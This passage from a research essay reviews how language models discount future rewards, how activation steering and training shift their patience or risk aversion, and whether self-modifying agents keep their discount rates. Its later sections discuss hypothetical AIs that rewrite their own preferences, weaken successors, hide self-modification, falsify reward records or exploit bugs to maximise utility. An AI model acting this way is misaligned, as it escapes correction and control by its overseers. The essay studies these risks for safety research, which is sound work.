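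Small changes of wording made little difference. Fish and colleagues tried 36 names for the user on each of six models. The choice of model explained 97.9 percent of the variation in the fitted rates, and the choice of name about 0.3 percent. This is a mild test, since a name gives a model no new reason to prefer either option, but it is some evidence that the answers are not mostly noise.

The delay mattered more. The table shows the annual rate that fitted six of the models at each delay.

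| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus each had a nearly constant rate across delays, as an exponential discounter would. Several other models had a much higher rate at one month. Fish and colleagues suggest that these models may be allowing for the inconvenience of any wait, however short. In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month because the user might need the cash, the payer might default, and $5 was not worth the effort of keeping track of the debt. Fish and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, from 2025 work by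 Mazeika and colleagues, that models discount hyperbolically.

The two explanations predict different rates for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A hyperbola that gives about 25 percent at one month would still give about 24 percent at six months, 22 percent at one year and 16 percent at five years. If the model instead charges a fixed $1.25 for any wait and discounts at 10 percent a year, the fitted rates would be about 25, 12.5, 11 and 10 percent, close to what Fish and colleagues measured. GPT-4o's rates fit the same pattern, with a charge of about 60 cents and a discount rate of 5 percent a year. A fixed charge fits these two models much better than a hyperbola does, but it can't explain why Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rises again at five years.

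*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found less orderly time preferences than EconEvals did. It fitted surfaces showing how often a model waits, given the delay and the size of the later sum. These surfaces should rise steadily as the sum grows and fall steadily as the delay grows, but most did not have this shape. The paper also found that models that reason in writing before they answer more often follow the basic rules of consistent choice, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. EconEvals asked every model to think its decision through, which may partly explain the difference in results.

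### A questionnaire designed for people

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested models with a standard 27-question survey that the psychologist Kris Kirby developed for people. One question asks whether the respondent would prefer $54 today or $55 in 117 days. The researchers estimated that the models' discount rate, k, was between an eighth and a third of the human rate of about 0.013 per day.

These models still look much less patient than the ones in EconEvals. Their k values, a third to an eighth of 0.013, are roughly 0.004 to 0.0016. At 0.004, a model would require about $112 in a month to give up $100 now, and at 0.0016 it would require about $105. In EconEvals, Gemini 3 Pro Preview required about $102 and GPT-5 only about $100.45. Part of the gap may be because Rios-Sialer and colleagues worked largely with small models. They also found that reasoning in writing made a 4-billion-parameter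 model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

The questionnaire also tests few values of k in the range where models' answers seem to fall. For each size of reward, it tests only nine values, from 0.00016 to 0.25. A respondent who takes $67 today over $75 in 119 days, but gives up $69 today for $85 in 91 days, has a k between 0.0010 and 0.0025. The usual scoring method reports the geometric midpoint, 0.0016, so two models' k values could differ by more than a factor of two and still get the same score. If several models share a score, the most likely reason is that their k values fall between the same two tested values.

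The questionnaire also can't measure discount rates below about 6 percent a year, so it couldn't distinguish GPT-5's rate of about 5 percent from zero. It can show that a model is more patient than most people, but not precisely how patient. Its questions appear in many published papers, so a model may have seen them, along with discussions of the sensible answers, during pretraining.

### A deadline that makes patience irrelevant

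In a different test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to choose between an investment that paid $20,000 in six months and one that paid $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Some of the 960 prompts included a deadline. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so the right choice did not depend on a discount rate.

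Qwen3-4B picked the investment that could not pay out by the deadline in 47 to 53 percent of these cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the model was mostly responding to the order in which the options appeared. The size of the later payment had almost no effect. Without a deadline, the model kept its preference when the researchers swapped the order.

Of the 29 other models they tested, only the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3, all leading commercial models, chose correctly in 95 to 100 percent of cases. To do this, the smaller Claude models used a crude either-or rule that failed at longer horizons. A high score on one set of deadlines is therefore weak evidence that a model is comparing dates.

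Models' answers to the prompts without a deadline fit a discount rate only loosely. Preferring $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months implies a rate below about 17 percent a year, and refusing even $500,000 implies a rate above about 34 percent. An agent with a rate of 25 percent would refuse the $100,000 but accept the $500,000. Yet, as noted earlier, the size of the later payment made little difference to most models. Choices between these sums can't show whether a model that always waits has a rate of 5 percent, as in EconEvals, or a habit of recommending long-term investments.

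Rios-Sialer and colleagues also examined Qwen3-4B's internal activity to find the source of its choices. The activity arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, but at the point where the user's message ended and the model's answer began, it separated only short-term from long-term. If that distinction drives the choice, the model is sorting the question into one of two kinds rather than multiplying each payment by a weight for its delay. This is close to what the many-habits view predicts.

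### The same question about risk

Research on models' attitudes to risk, which covers more recent models, has run into a similar dispute. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured what share of a gamble's expected value a model would give up to avoid the risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5 percent at the lowest stakes and roughly 15 percent at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero at $10 to about 8 percent. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The larger models may be reproducing a pattern in human choices, or their later training may have taught them to be more cautious when more is at stake.

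An experiment that used only one payment size would not have shown this change. EconEvals held the immediate payment at $100, so a model with a steady discount rate in that test might still apply a different rate to $10 million.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues the opposite, that some models have stable risk-taking "personalities" that differ from one model to another. The two findings are compatible if a model's caution rises with the stakes in a regular way. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that the order of the options, and whether they were worded as gains or losses, affected the choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models. Comparisons between open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was an important cause of the difference.

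The many-habits view therefore seems right about small models and many conversational ones. It is less convincing for a model like GPT-5, which answered thousands of questions about money almost as if it had a single rate. Fish and colleagues leave open whether that rate would also predict its choices in other settings.

### Whose time preference the answers show

Answers about a user's money, even if perfectly consistent, are weak evidence of the model's own time preferences. The user in EconEvals can invest the $100, so a good adviser would recommend waiting only if the later sum is more than the $100 would grow to in savings. A model could give this advice whether it valued the user's welfare in a thousand years or valued nothing after the present conversation but had learned to give good answers. Most of the fitted rates are close to ordinary returns on savings and investments, which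 suggests that the models are calculating which option is financially better for the user.

Another result from EconEvals supports this reading. Fish and colleagues told models that the user wanted choices consistent with a particular interest rate, from 1 to 20 percent, and offered sums just above and just below the point of indifference. The 15 models tested chose correctly 94 to 100 percent of the time. One sentence in the prompt was enough to replace whatever rate the model would have used, whereas a preference of the model's own would presumably be harder to displace.

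The answers do show how a model chooses for someone who has not given it a discount rate. This matters because people will delegate such decisions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview would choose a smaller, earlier sum for its user more often than GPT-5 would.

To learn about a model's own aims, researchers would need to offer it choices whose outcomes matter to its projects. An agent halfway through a long piece of research could choose between an hour of extra computing time today and three hours next week. If it ran many such projects with different deadlines, researchers could separate what the work required from any general preference for getting resources sooner. Even then, they would learn only how the agent trades off resources for an assigned task. A model with a hidden long-term goal, like Carlsmith's coin collector, might also recognise the test.

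### Steering a model while it runs

Researchers can use activation steering to shift a model's time preference without retraining it. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. If some direction in the space of these numbers corresponds to long-term thinking, adding a small vector in that direction to the activations while the model runs should make its answers focus more on the long term.

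In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk tried this on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. They began with 500 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. For example, a question about planning an initiative had the answers "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". They ran the model on both answers to 400 of these questions and recorded its activations at seven of its 64 layers. At each layer, they averaged the activations for all the long-term answers and subtracted the average for all the short-term ones:

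d = μ(long) − μ(short)

On the other 100 questions, which were kept to check the result, the direction d identified long-term answers with 96 percent accuracy at its best layer. On 300 questions that did not explicitly mention time, its accuracy was 77 percent.

To steer the model, they scaled d to length 1, multiplied it by α, and added the result to the activations at the end of the question and at every token of the answer. A positive α pushes the model towards the long term and a negative one towards the short term. The largest value they used was 128, which in the first set of tests amounted to between 36 and 63 percent of the usual size of the activations.

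On the held-out questions, the unsteered model picked the long-term answer 77 percent of the time. At the most responsive layer, the strongest steering towards the long term raised this to 93 percent, and the strongest steering towards the short term lowered it to 34 percent.

#### From long-term answers to money

Mráz and Shenk then asked the model the 768 questions about money described in the previous section, none of which they had used to find the direction. For each delay, they estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to choose it. Averaged over delays from one hour to ten years, this multiple was 2.67 without steering. The strongest steering towards the short term raised it to 8.34, and the strongest towards the long term lowered it to 1.12.

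Most of the change came at long delays. For a payment ten years away, the multiple was more than 56 times as high under short-term steering as under long-term steering. This is a lower bound, because the short-term version refused every ten-year offer, even the largest, which was 100 times the immediate sum. The corresponding annual rates were under 6 percent with long-term steering and at least 46 percent with short-term steering. At a typical delay the effect was much smaller, with a median ratio of 4.9.

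Strong steering in any direction might disturb a model's answers, so Mráz and Shenk repeated the tests with random directions of the same length, at right angles to the original. On the held-out questions, these moved the share of long-term answers by at most 5.6 percentage points. On the money questions, the ratio between negative and positive steering ranged from 0.39 to 1.69 depending on the layer, so random steering sometimes had the reverse effect. With the original direction, the ratio was between 4.55 and 14.46 at every layer tested. This is good evidence that the original direction represents something about time and that the results are not just due to damage to the model.

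The direction may also encode other differences between the answers. Long-term answers in the training questions were often more abstract and focused on prevention, while short-term ones were more practical and urgent. For example, one pair about a failing system contrasts redesigning the architecture with containing the damage. Adding the direction could make the model sound more like a strategist, who would tend to recommend waiting for the larger sum. Questions where the abstract, preventive answer is also the quick one would distinguish the two possibilities.

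#### Effects on planning

Mráz and Shenk also tested the steered model on TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning multi-day trips within a budget. They gave it 180 requests and counted how many commonsense checks its plans passed. Moderate steering towards the long term improved the score, and steering towards the short term lowered it. The strongest long-term steering also lowered it, probably because it made the text less coherent.

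Almost none of the plans met every requirement, even without steering, so the test measured small improvements in poor plans. Still, the result suggests that a designer who wants an impatient model for safety might not be able to lower its patience by steering without also lowering its ability to plan. Planning a holiday requires keeping track of several days at once, not caring about the distant future, yet steering the model towards the short term made it worse at this.

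#### Results in a smaller model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a similar method to steer Qwen3-4B. At the best setting, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. The strongest long-term steering of the larger model multiplied the odds by about 4 on held-out questions, so the effects look similar in size, although the two studies measured them differently. In open-ended writing, steering moved the smaller model from the language of emergencies to the language of strategy. Its output began to deteriorate when the steering was only slightly stronger than the best setting.

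In the small model, a simple classifier distinguished short-term from long-term answers most accurately at layer 26, but steering there had much less effect than at layers 19 to 22. Finding a clear signal for patience inside a model therefore does not guarantee that changing the signal would change the model's choices. The two studies are not fully independent, because Shenk worked on both and both used Qwen3 models.

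#### How steering compares with a prompt

Mráz and Shenk did not compare steering with simply asking the model to think long-term, and EconEvals suggests that a plain instruction would be very effective. Tak and colleagues made that comparison for emotions and risk. When they prompted a model to be mildly afraid, it refused every gamble, however good the odds, and softer wording did not reliably reduce the effect. Steering the activations towards fear produced smaller shifts that grew with the strength of the steering and still depended on the payoff. Steering was less reliable than prompting but easier to adjust. If the same is true of patience, steering would suit a developer who wants a particular degree of impatience rather than the maximum.

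Neither method gives the model a lasting rate. The effect of steering ends when the software stops adding the direction, and no formula converts a value of α into a percentage per year. Anyone with access to a model's activations could also steer it for their own purposes, for example to make an AI financial adviser recommend quick purchases.

### Training a preference on small stakes

A lasting change requires training. Nobody appears to have trained a language model to have a chosen discount rate and then checked whether it keeps that rate in situations very different from its training examples, but researchers have tried something similar with risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before, so that they would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The purpose is safety, since such a system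 would prefer a small, dependable payment to a risky attempt to seize power.

The formula it recommends resembles exponential discounting:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the system's wealth, u is how much it values that wealth, and α sets how cautious it is. (This α is unrelated to the strength of steering.) With α = 0.01 per dollar, the system values the first $69 as much as all the wealth beyond it, just as an exponential discounter gives the time before its half-life as much weight as all the time after. The formula also simplifies training, because a system that follows it makes the same choice between two gambles however rich it already is. Trainers can therefore work out the right answer without knowing what else the system owns or expects to receive.

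Forethought describes several ways to instil risk aversion in a model. Developers could write it into the document that sets out how their models should behave, then train on that document. They could train the model on invented texts that describe AI systems as risk-averse, or reward it for risk-averse answers to hypothetical questions. They could also add a steering vector to the model's activations while it runs.

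Its more ambitious proposals involve real payments. In "resource lottery training", a model might choose between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The trainers reward the choice that fits the formula, run the lottery, and let the model decide how to spend what it wins, subject to safety checks. Another proposal adds payments to ordinary training tasks, using a rule that ensures the behaviour earning the most reward is also the one a risk-averse agent would choose for the money.

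Forethought is cautiously optimistic because the target is simple, trainers can score it accurately, and many degrees of risk aversion would work. It cites an experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. A person commenting online on *Risk-Averse AIs* found it odd to expect that developers could make a superintelligence risk-averse if they couldn't stop it from wanting to fill the universe with paperclips. A co-author of the proposal replied that success was uncertain and only likely enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The objection is serious, though a general attitude to risk might be easier to teach than a complete set of good aims.

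#### Whether the training generalises

Trainers can realistically offer a model only small gambles, but safety depends on how it would treat enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make Qwen3-8B choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then tested it on choices with astronomically high stakes. They repeated the work on smaller and larger Qwen models and on models from Google and Meta.

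The caution often carried over, but not consistently enough to be a safeguard. Even the best of the trained models chose the risky option, labelled "rebelling" in the test, about a third of the time when the stakes were astronomical. That is a large improvement, but a system that faced several such choices would probably take the risky option at least once. If the choices were independent, the chance of refusing five in a row would be about 13 percent.

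*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that another method, character training, also works outside the training examples. It teaches a model to behave like a character its developers have described in writing. In Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, the amount of training text mattered far more than any other choice the researchers examined. They leave open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to make dependable bargains with the model.

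### A matching test for time preference

The same design would work for discount rates. Suppose a developer wants a model with a half-life of three months, which should be indifferent between $100 now and about $126 in a month. The trainers could offer choices with delays of up to a month, reward the answers that fit this rate, and actually make the payments. They would then ask about delays of a year and ten years, which were not part of this training.

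Tests with short delays can't show exactly what the model has learned. The table shows how large a later payment would have to be for the model to choose it over $100 now, under three possibilities for what it learned. All three fit its training at a one-month delay.

| What the model learned | 1 month | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting, half-life of three months | $126 | $1,600 | $110 trillion |
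| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 0.26 per month | $126 | $412 | $3,220 |
| The new rate for short delays, 5% a year for long ones | $126 | $105 | $165 |

A model with the intended rate would turn down $100 trillion in ten years for $100 today. Most people would think this absurd, and a model trained on a great deal of human financial advice may well revert to ordinary answers at such delays. Risk training has the same problem, since Forethought's example system would prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of owning the universe. In both cases, the behaviour that safety requires is least like anything in human text in the situations trainers are least able to check.

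Researchers should also test the model on things other than money, such as computing time or the completion of a project. Some questions should give dates instead of delays, and others should use much larger sums. A comparison group should get the same questions and amount of training, but with a rate of 5 percent a year, so that researchers can tell whether a change in the first group came from its rate or just from answering thousands of questions about payments.

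Low discount rates would be harder to teach than high ones. Over a week, a rate of 5 percent a year adds about 10 cents to $100, and a model could easily treat that as too small to matter. Trainers could ask about hypothetical delays of decades, but a model can learn to give the rewarded answers without acting on them elsewhere.

The comparison with risk is weaker in two ways. A lottery can pay out immediately, even at long odds, but a training run ends long before a payment due in ten years could be made. A model might also learn to take the early payment only because it expects to be replaced, and that preference could disappear once someone guarantees that it won't be.

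Forethought's formula also caps the value of any amount of wealth at 1. Exponential discounting has no such cap, so a large enough distant reward could still outweigh anything available today.

Training a model to be impatient could also reduce its usefulness more than training it to be cautious. A model that is cautious with its own small budget can still recommend a bold investment to a client. The examples used to train impatience would have to separate the model's own resources from the user's just as clearly. Otherwise, a model trained to take $100 today over a larger sum later would start advising users to cash out their pensions.

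Training a model to be impatient could also affect its broader character. Forethought worries that risk-averse training might lead a model to imitate the risk-averse people in human writing, some of whom are timid or easily satisfied. Similarly, the people in human writing who always take money now rather than later include gamblers, addicts and thieves, and a model trained to be impatient might pick up their other traits.

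## Whether an AI would keep the rate it was given

If developers give an AI the discount rate they chose, the AI might later be able to change that rate by rewriting its own code or designing the model that replaces it. Whether it would want to change the rate depends partly on the shape of its discount curve, because with most shapes an agent's later preferences conflict with its earlier ones.

### A choice that reverses as it gets closer

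Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically, with the human benchmark of k = 0.013 per day, and can have either $50 on one date or $80 sixty days later.

| Time until the $50 | Present value of the $50 | Present value of the $80 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50.00 | $44.94 | $50 |
| 100 days | $21.74 | $25.97 | $80 |

With 100 days to go, the agent plans to wait for the $80. If it is free to reconsider, it changes its mind about 23 days before it could collect the $50. An exponential discounter never changes its mind this way, because it multiplies the value of the $80 by the same factor, e^(−60ρ), relative to the $50, however far away the two payments are.

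In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) distinguished between weighting a future event by its date and weighting it by how far away it is. His example was a glass of champagne next 26 September. He might look forward to it because that day is his birthday, or he might give it a certain weight because it is so many months away. As the date approaches, the importance of the birthday stays the same, but the weight that depends on distance changes. Strotz proved that an agent whose weights depend on distance will stick to its plans only if it discounts exponentially, at a constant rate. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

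Access to credit can hide the conflict in an agent's choices about money, as the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy point out in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI). An agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. At 5 percent interest a year, the agent in the table could choose the $80, borrow about $79 against it and have the cash today. Reversals are therefore more likely to affect outcomes that an agent can't borrow against, such as the date it finishes a piece of work.

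### Counting from a fixed date

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, generalised Strotz's result to agents whose discounting changes as they age. Let w_k(t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a constant α_k such that

w_k(t) = α_k · w₁(t) for every t from k onwards.

The later self can scale all the remaining weights up or down, but only by the same proportion, because the agent's choices depend on the ratios between them.

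Any discount that the agent counts from a fixed date meets this condition. Suppose the agent in the table counts from the day someone switches it on. On day 100, it still weights that day by 1/2.3 and day 160 by 1/3.08, so it waits for the $80 as planned. But it also becomes more patient, as its discount rate falls from 1.3 percent a day at the start to 0.57 percent a day by day 100 and about 10 percent a year after a decade.

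Other fixed-date curves make an agent more impatient with age instead. An agent that values all rewards equally until a set date, and nothing afterwards, has less and less future to care about as that date approaches. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which analyses an idealised learning agent, extends its results to time-consistent discounts that fall faster than exponentially, which also make an agent more impatient with age. Time consistency therefore guarantees that an agent will keep its plans, but only exponential discounting also guarantees that its rate will stay the same.

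*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several discount curves on a simulated planner. At each step, the planner could take 4 points immediately or continue along a six-step route to 1,000 points. With exponential discounting, it always kept to its plans, whatever discount factor was tested. With a fixed-date curve that flattens over time, it also kept to its plans, but it took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to collect the large one, and eventually collected only the large one.

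With hyperbolic discounting counted from the present, the planner was consistent at ten of the eleven settings. At the other, at each of 200 steps, it planned to take 4 points now and set off for the 1,000 points on the next step. Lamont and colleagues call this "eternally procrastinating". The planner finished with 792 points, compared with 33,000 for one that always took the long route.

A horizon that moves forward with the agent can do even more damage. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop for a reward that grows with each step it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent counts only rewards from the current step and the next. Stopping at the next step always gives a larger reward than stopping now, so the agent never stops and never gets anything. Holtman's planner has this kind of moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs with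 moving horizons rarely seem to suffer badly, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

Hyperbolic discounting doesn't always lead to conflict, because the agent's reason for discounting may change with experience. In Sozou's result from the opening section, the agent is unsure of the hazard rate and lowers its estimate the longer it survives. After m days, it should replace k with k/(1 + km), which is 0.0057 on day 100. The $80 in sixty days is then worth about $60 to it, so it waits as planned. Its patience grows exactly as the fixed-date curve describes, but because of what it has learned rather than a change in what it values.

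### An agent at odds with its later self

Strotz thought that people who foresee their own reversals can either bind their later selves, for example by joining the army or a Christmas savings club, or restrict themselves to plans they will actually carry out. Lattimore and Hutter formalize the second option by treating each later self as another player in a game. In the stopping example, an agent that reasons this way can stop at the second step and collect 2/3.

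An AI might be able to bind itself far more effectively than a person can. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an AGI that weights rewards t periods away by 1/(1 + t) and can edit its own preferences. It could lock in its present plans by changing the weight to

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of periods since the edit. This is hyperbolic discounting from a fixed date, so the agent's rate falls for as long as it runs. A designer who relied on the agent's impatience for safety would slowly lose it, because the agent would be protecting the plans it made while it was impatient.

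Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an AGI's preferences emerged unpredictably from its code, they would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, since most ways of discounting are. This argument is weak, because the number of possible ways to discount is poor evidence of which ones training would produce, and exponential discounting, which is time-consistent, is one of the simplest. They point out, more convincingly, that economists' definition of rationality doesn't require exponential discounting, so a highly capable agent could disagree with its later self without making a mistake.

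They also give reasons why such an agent might leave its preferences alone. Its developers might have blocked the change, or it might dislike altering itself. It might delay the edit because making it would show people that it can modify itself. It could also control its later self in other ways, such as by making that self less intelligent or limiting its access to information. The weakened successor might then follow the old plan because it knows a more capable mind made it. But this would work only if the earlier self could foresee the situations its successor would face, and a less intelligent successor might also make poor decisions.

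### Why an exponential discounter would refuse to become patient

An exponential discounter doesn't have this motive to change its rate. Suppose its half-life is one year, meaning that each year of delay halves the value it places on a reward, and someone offers to extend the half-life to ten years. It expects to choose soon between 100 units of something it values and 150 units a year later. At its present rate, the later option is worth 75 units, so it would take the 100. With the longer half-life, it would take the 150. It refuses the change because, by its present standards, it would lose 25 units.

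The argument assumes that the agent judges its future by its present preferences. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and evaluates them with its current utility function. They describe a chess program that finds a bug in its interface and uses it to set its own utility permanently to the maximum.

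Their proof holds the discount factor fixed, but a similar design fault could remove an agent's discount rate. If rewards are at most 1 per step, an agent can expect a total of at most 10 with a discount factor of 0.9, and at most 100 with a factor of 0.99. An agent that scored each possible future with whatever factor it would have by then would see raising its factor from 0.9 to 0.99 as a tenfold gain in the maximum total it could expect.

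In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) argued that, under common assumptions, agents would choose not to modify their utility functions. His model allows discount curves of many shapes. However, it assumes that the agent will always choose what is best by its current discount weights, and generally only an exponential discounter can rely on that assumption.

A commenter on the researcher Stuart Armstrong's post *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* took the opposite view, that self-modifying agents would quickly correct their discounting wherever it got in the way of their goals. As evidence, the commenter said that a little education leads most investors to lengthen their horizons by a factor of 10 to 100. But those investors presumably wanted a comfortable retirement all along and had misjudged how to get one. An AI would likewise correct any mistaken estimate of risk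 or returns, but not a pure time preference.

An AI might still have reason to change its discount rate if other agents can see the change. Miller and Yampolskiy cite Stephen Omohundro's point that an agent might benefit from visibly altering its goals, for example so that nobody can profitably blackmail it. Similarly, a customer might pay an AI a large sum today for ten years of careful maintenance, but only if the customer could verify that the AI would still care about year ten. Even a very impatient AI might agree to become patient in return for that immediate payment.

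### Successors with a different rate

An agent has reason to keep its discount rate only to the extent that it cares about the period in which the rate would matter. An AI with a half-life of one day that is building its own replacement gives the period after the tenth day only 1/1024 of its total weight, or about 0.1 percent. Suppose it can either build a replacement as impatient as itself or use a patient model that is already available. If the patient model would do 0.2 percent better over the first ten days, the impatient AI should choose it, whatever happens afterwards. An agent with a half-life of three years gives more than 99 percent of its weight to the period after the tenth day, so it would examine the replacement's long-term aims much more carefully.

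The impatient AI would still object to a replacement that began by investing everything for later. But a patient replacement may have its own reasons to do good work in its first ten days, such as to avoid being replaced itself. The impatient AI would then have almost no reason to reject it.

The higher a system's discount rate, the less it cares whether its successors share that rate. This is a serious problem for designers who choose a very high rate for safety, because they could rely very little on the system's own interest in preserving its goals and would have to control what it builds.

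### Time travel

Armstrong's post describes a stranger consequence of discounting from a fixed date. Suppose an agent discounts at 10 percent a year and believes there is a 0.1 percent chance that time travel is possible. After 70 years, a reward counts for roughly a thousandth as much as the same reward in the agent's first year. A 0.1 percent chance of returning to that first year is then worth about as much as anything the agent could do in the present. The past becomes relatively more valuable with every further year, so from then on the agent's best action is to search for a time machine.

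This behaviour is time-consistent. The young agent hardly cares what it will do in 70 years, so it loses almost nothing by letting its later self spend all its time on the search. The problem arises much sooner at the extreme rates designers might choose to keep a system short-sighted. Armstrong mentions a rate of 90 percent a second, which would reduce the weight on the present to a thousandth in three seconds.

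One commenter objected that the relevant probability is that the agent's own search would bring the discovery closer, not that time travel is possible at all. Another put the probability of useful time travel hundreds of orders of magnitude below 0.1 percent. Armstrong replied that exponential discounting would eventually offset the lower probability. Offsetting each additional 100 orders of magnitude takes about 2,200 years at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, which makes the problem remote for a patient system, but only 100 seconds at 90 percent a second.

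The problem may also arise without time travel. If an agent's utility depended on a stored record of its rewards and weighted the oldest entries most heavily, the agent would gain far more by falsifying an old entry than by earning a new reward.

Armstrong proposes repeatedly adjusting the agent's preferences so that the past never outweighs the present. At regular intervals, or even continuously, the designers would reduce the weight on everything before the current moment. They could set it to zero or have it decline with distance into the past, as it does into the future. The method comes from research on corrigibility, which aims to build systems that accept correction. Whenever the designers change the agent's utility function, they compensate the agent for any utility it loses, so that it has no reason to resist.

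The remedy has drawbacks. The agent needs compensation at every adjustment and no longer has a single set of preferences throughout its life. It could also build subagents to research time travel and bring resources back to the present, before the next adjustment removes its reason to want them. Armstrong suggests capping the agent's utility at any one time to make such schemes less worthwhile. The designers could raise the cap later, but until then it would also limit the agent's reward for legitimate work. In the comments, Armstrong said he would rather avoid discounting altogether and let facts such as expected future wealth produce similar effects. He regards the adjustment as a patch for designs that need a discount for practical reasons.

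### Systems that only roughly maximise

These arguments mostly concern agents that always choose the best available action, which no real system does. Some imperfections matter little. Lattimore and Hutter proved that if an agent's discount weights are nearly time-consistent, its changes of plan can make its results only slightly worse by its original standards. Rounding errors in an exponential discount, for example, won't make an agent procrastinate.

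Imperfect choices can be much more harmful in an agent that can rewrite itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose choices can fall short of the best possible total by up to ε. A loss of δ at step t reduces the total, as seen from the start, by only γ^(t−1)δ. The agent may therefore accept a modification that will eventually cost it as much as

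ε/γ^(t−1)

at step t, up to the point where it loses everything it could have gained. Suppose ε is 0.1 percent of the maximum total. With a discount factor of 0.99, the possible loss becomes complete after about 690 steps. With a factor of 0.9, this takes only 67 steps. Impatience speeds up the decline for the same reason that it makes an agent careless about its successors.

These figures are worst cases, because Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. They also found that an agent with the wrong discount factor, but otherwise perfect judgement, does no worse with the ability to self-modify than without it. Such an agent would keep acting on the wrong rate its developers gave it, and its performance would not get worse over time.

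Current language models are much further from the theory. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had two small Qwen3 models answer the standard questionnaire while playing a heroin user. The role raised k from 0.0025 to 0.0041 in one model and from 0.0016 to 0.0025 in the other. The shift is small on such a coarse scale, but a change of role was enough to produce it. When Tak and colleagues steered models towards sadness, some did not reliably wait more often when the daily premium for waiting was higher, so they had no definite rate to protect.

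GPT-5 answered consistently in EconEvals, which makes it a better candidate for keeping its rate, but an instruction in the prompt could override a model's usual rate in that study too. For now, how long a rate lasts depends far more on the people who write the prompts and retrain the models than on any model's interest in keeping it. That could change if AI systems consistently pursued outcomes at particular dates across many tasks and also played a large part in training their successors.

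## Whether impatience limits power-seeking and resistance to shutdown

The safety argument for a high discount rate is that the benefits of power usually take time to arrive, so an impatient system has less reason to seek power. The argument is sound for slow plans, but a high discount rate gives little protection against fast ones.

### Power as the ability to pursue many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They treat the world as a set of states that the agent moves between, and a goal as a reward for each state. For every goal, they take the best discounted return the agent could get from its present state, then average over the goals:

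POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the best achievable return from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. Without it, a patient agent would count as more powerful just because it gives future rewards more weight.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can settle permanently in either of two states, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Turner and colleagues also consider an agent that can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but must come straight back. Its power is 2/3 when γ is close to 0 and falls to 7/12 when γ is 1. When γ is close to 0, the agent considers only the next step, so having to come back does not reduce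 its power.

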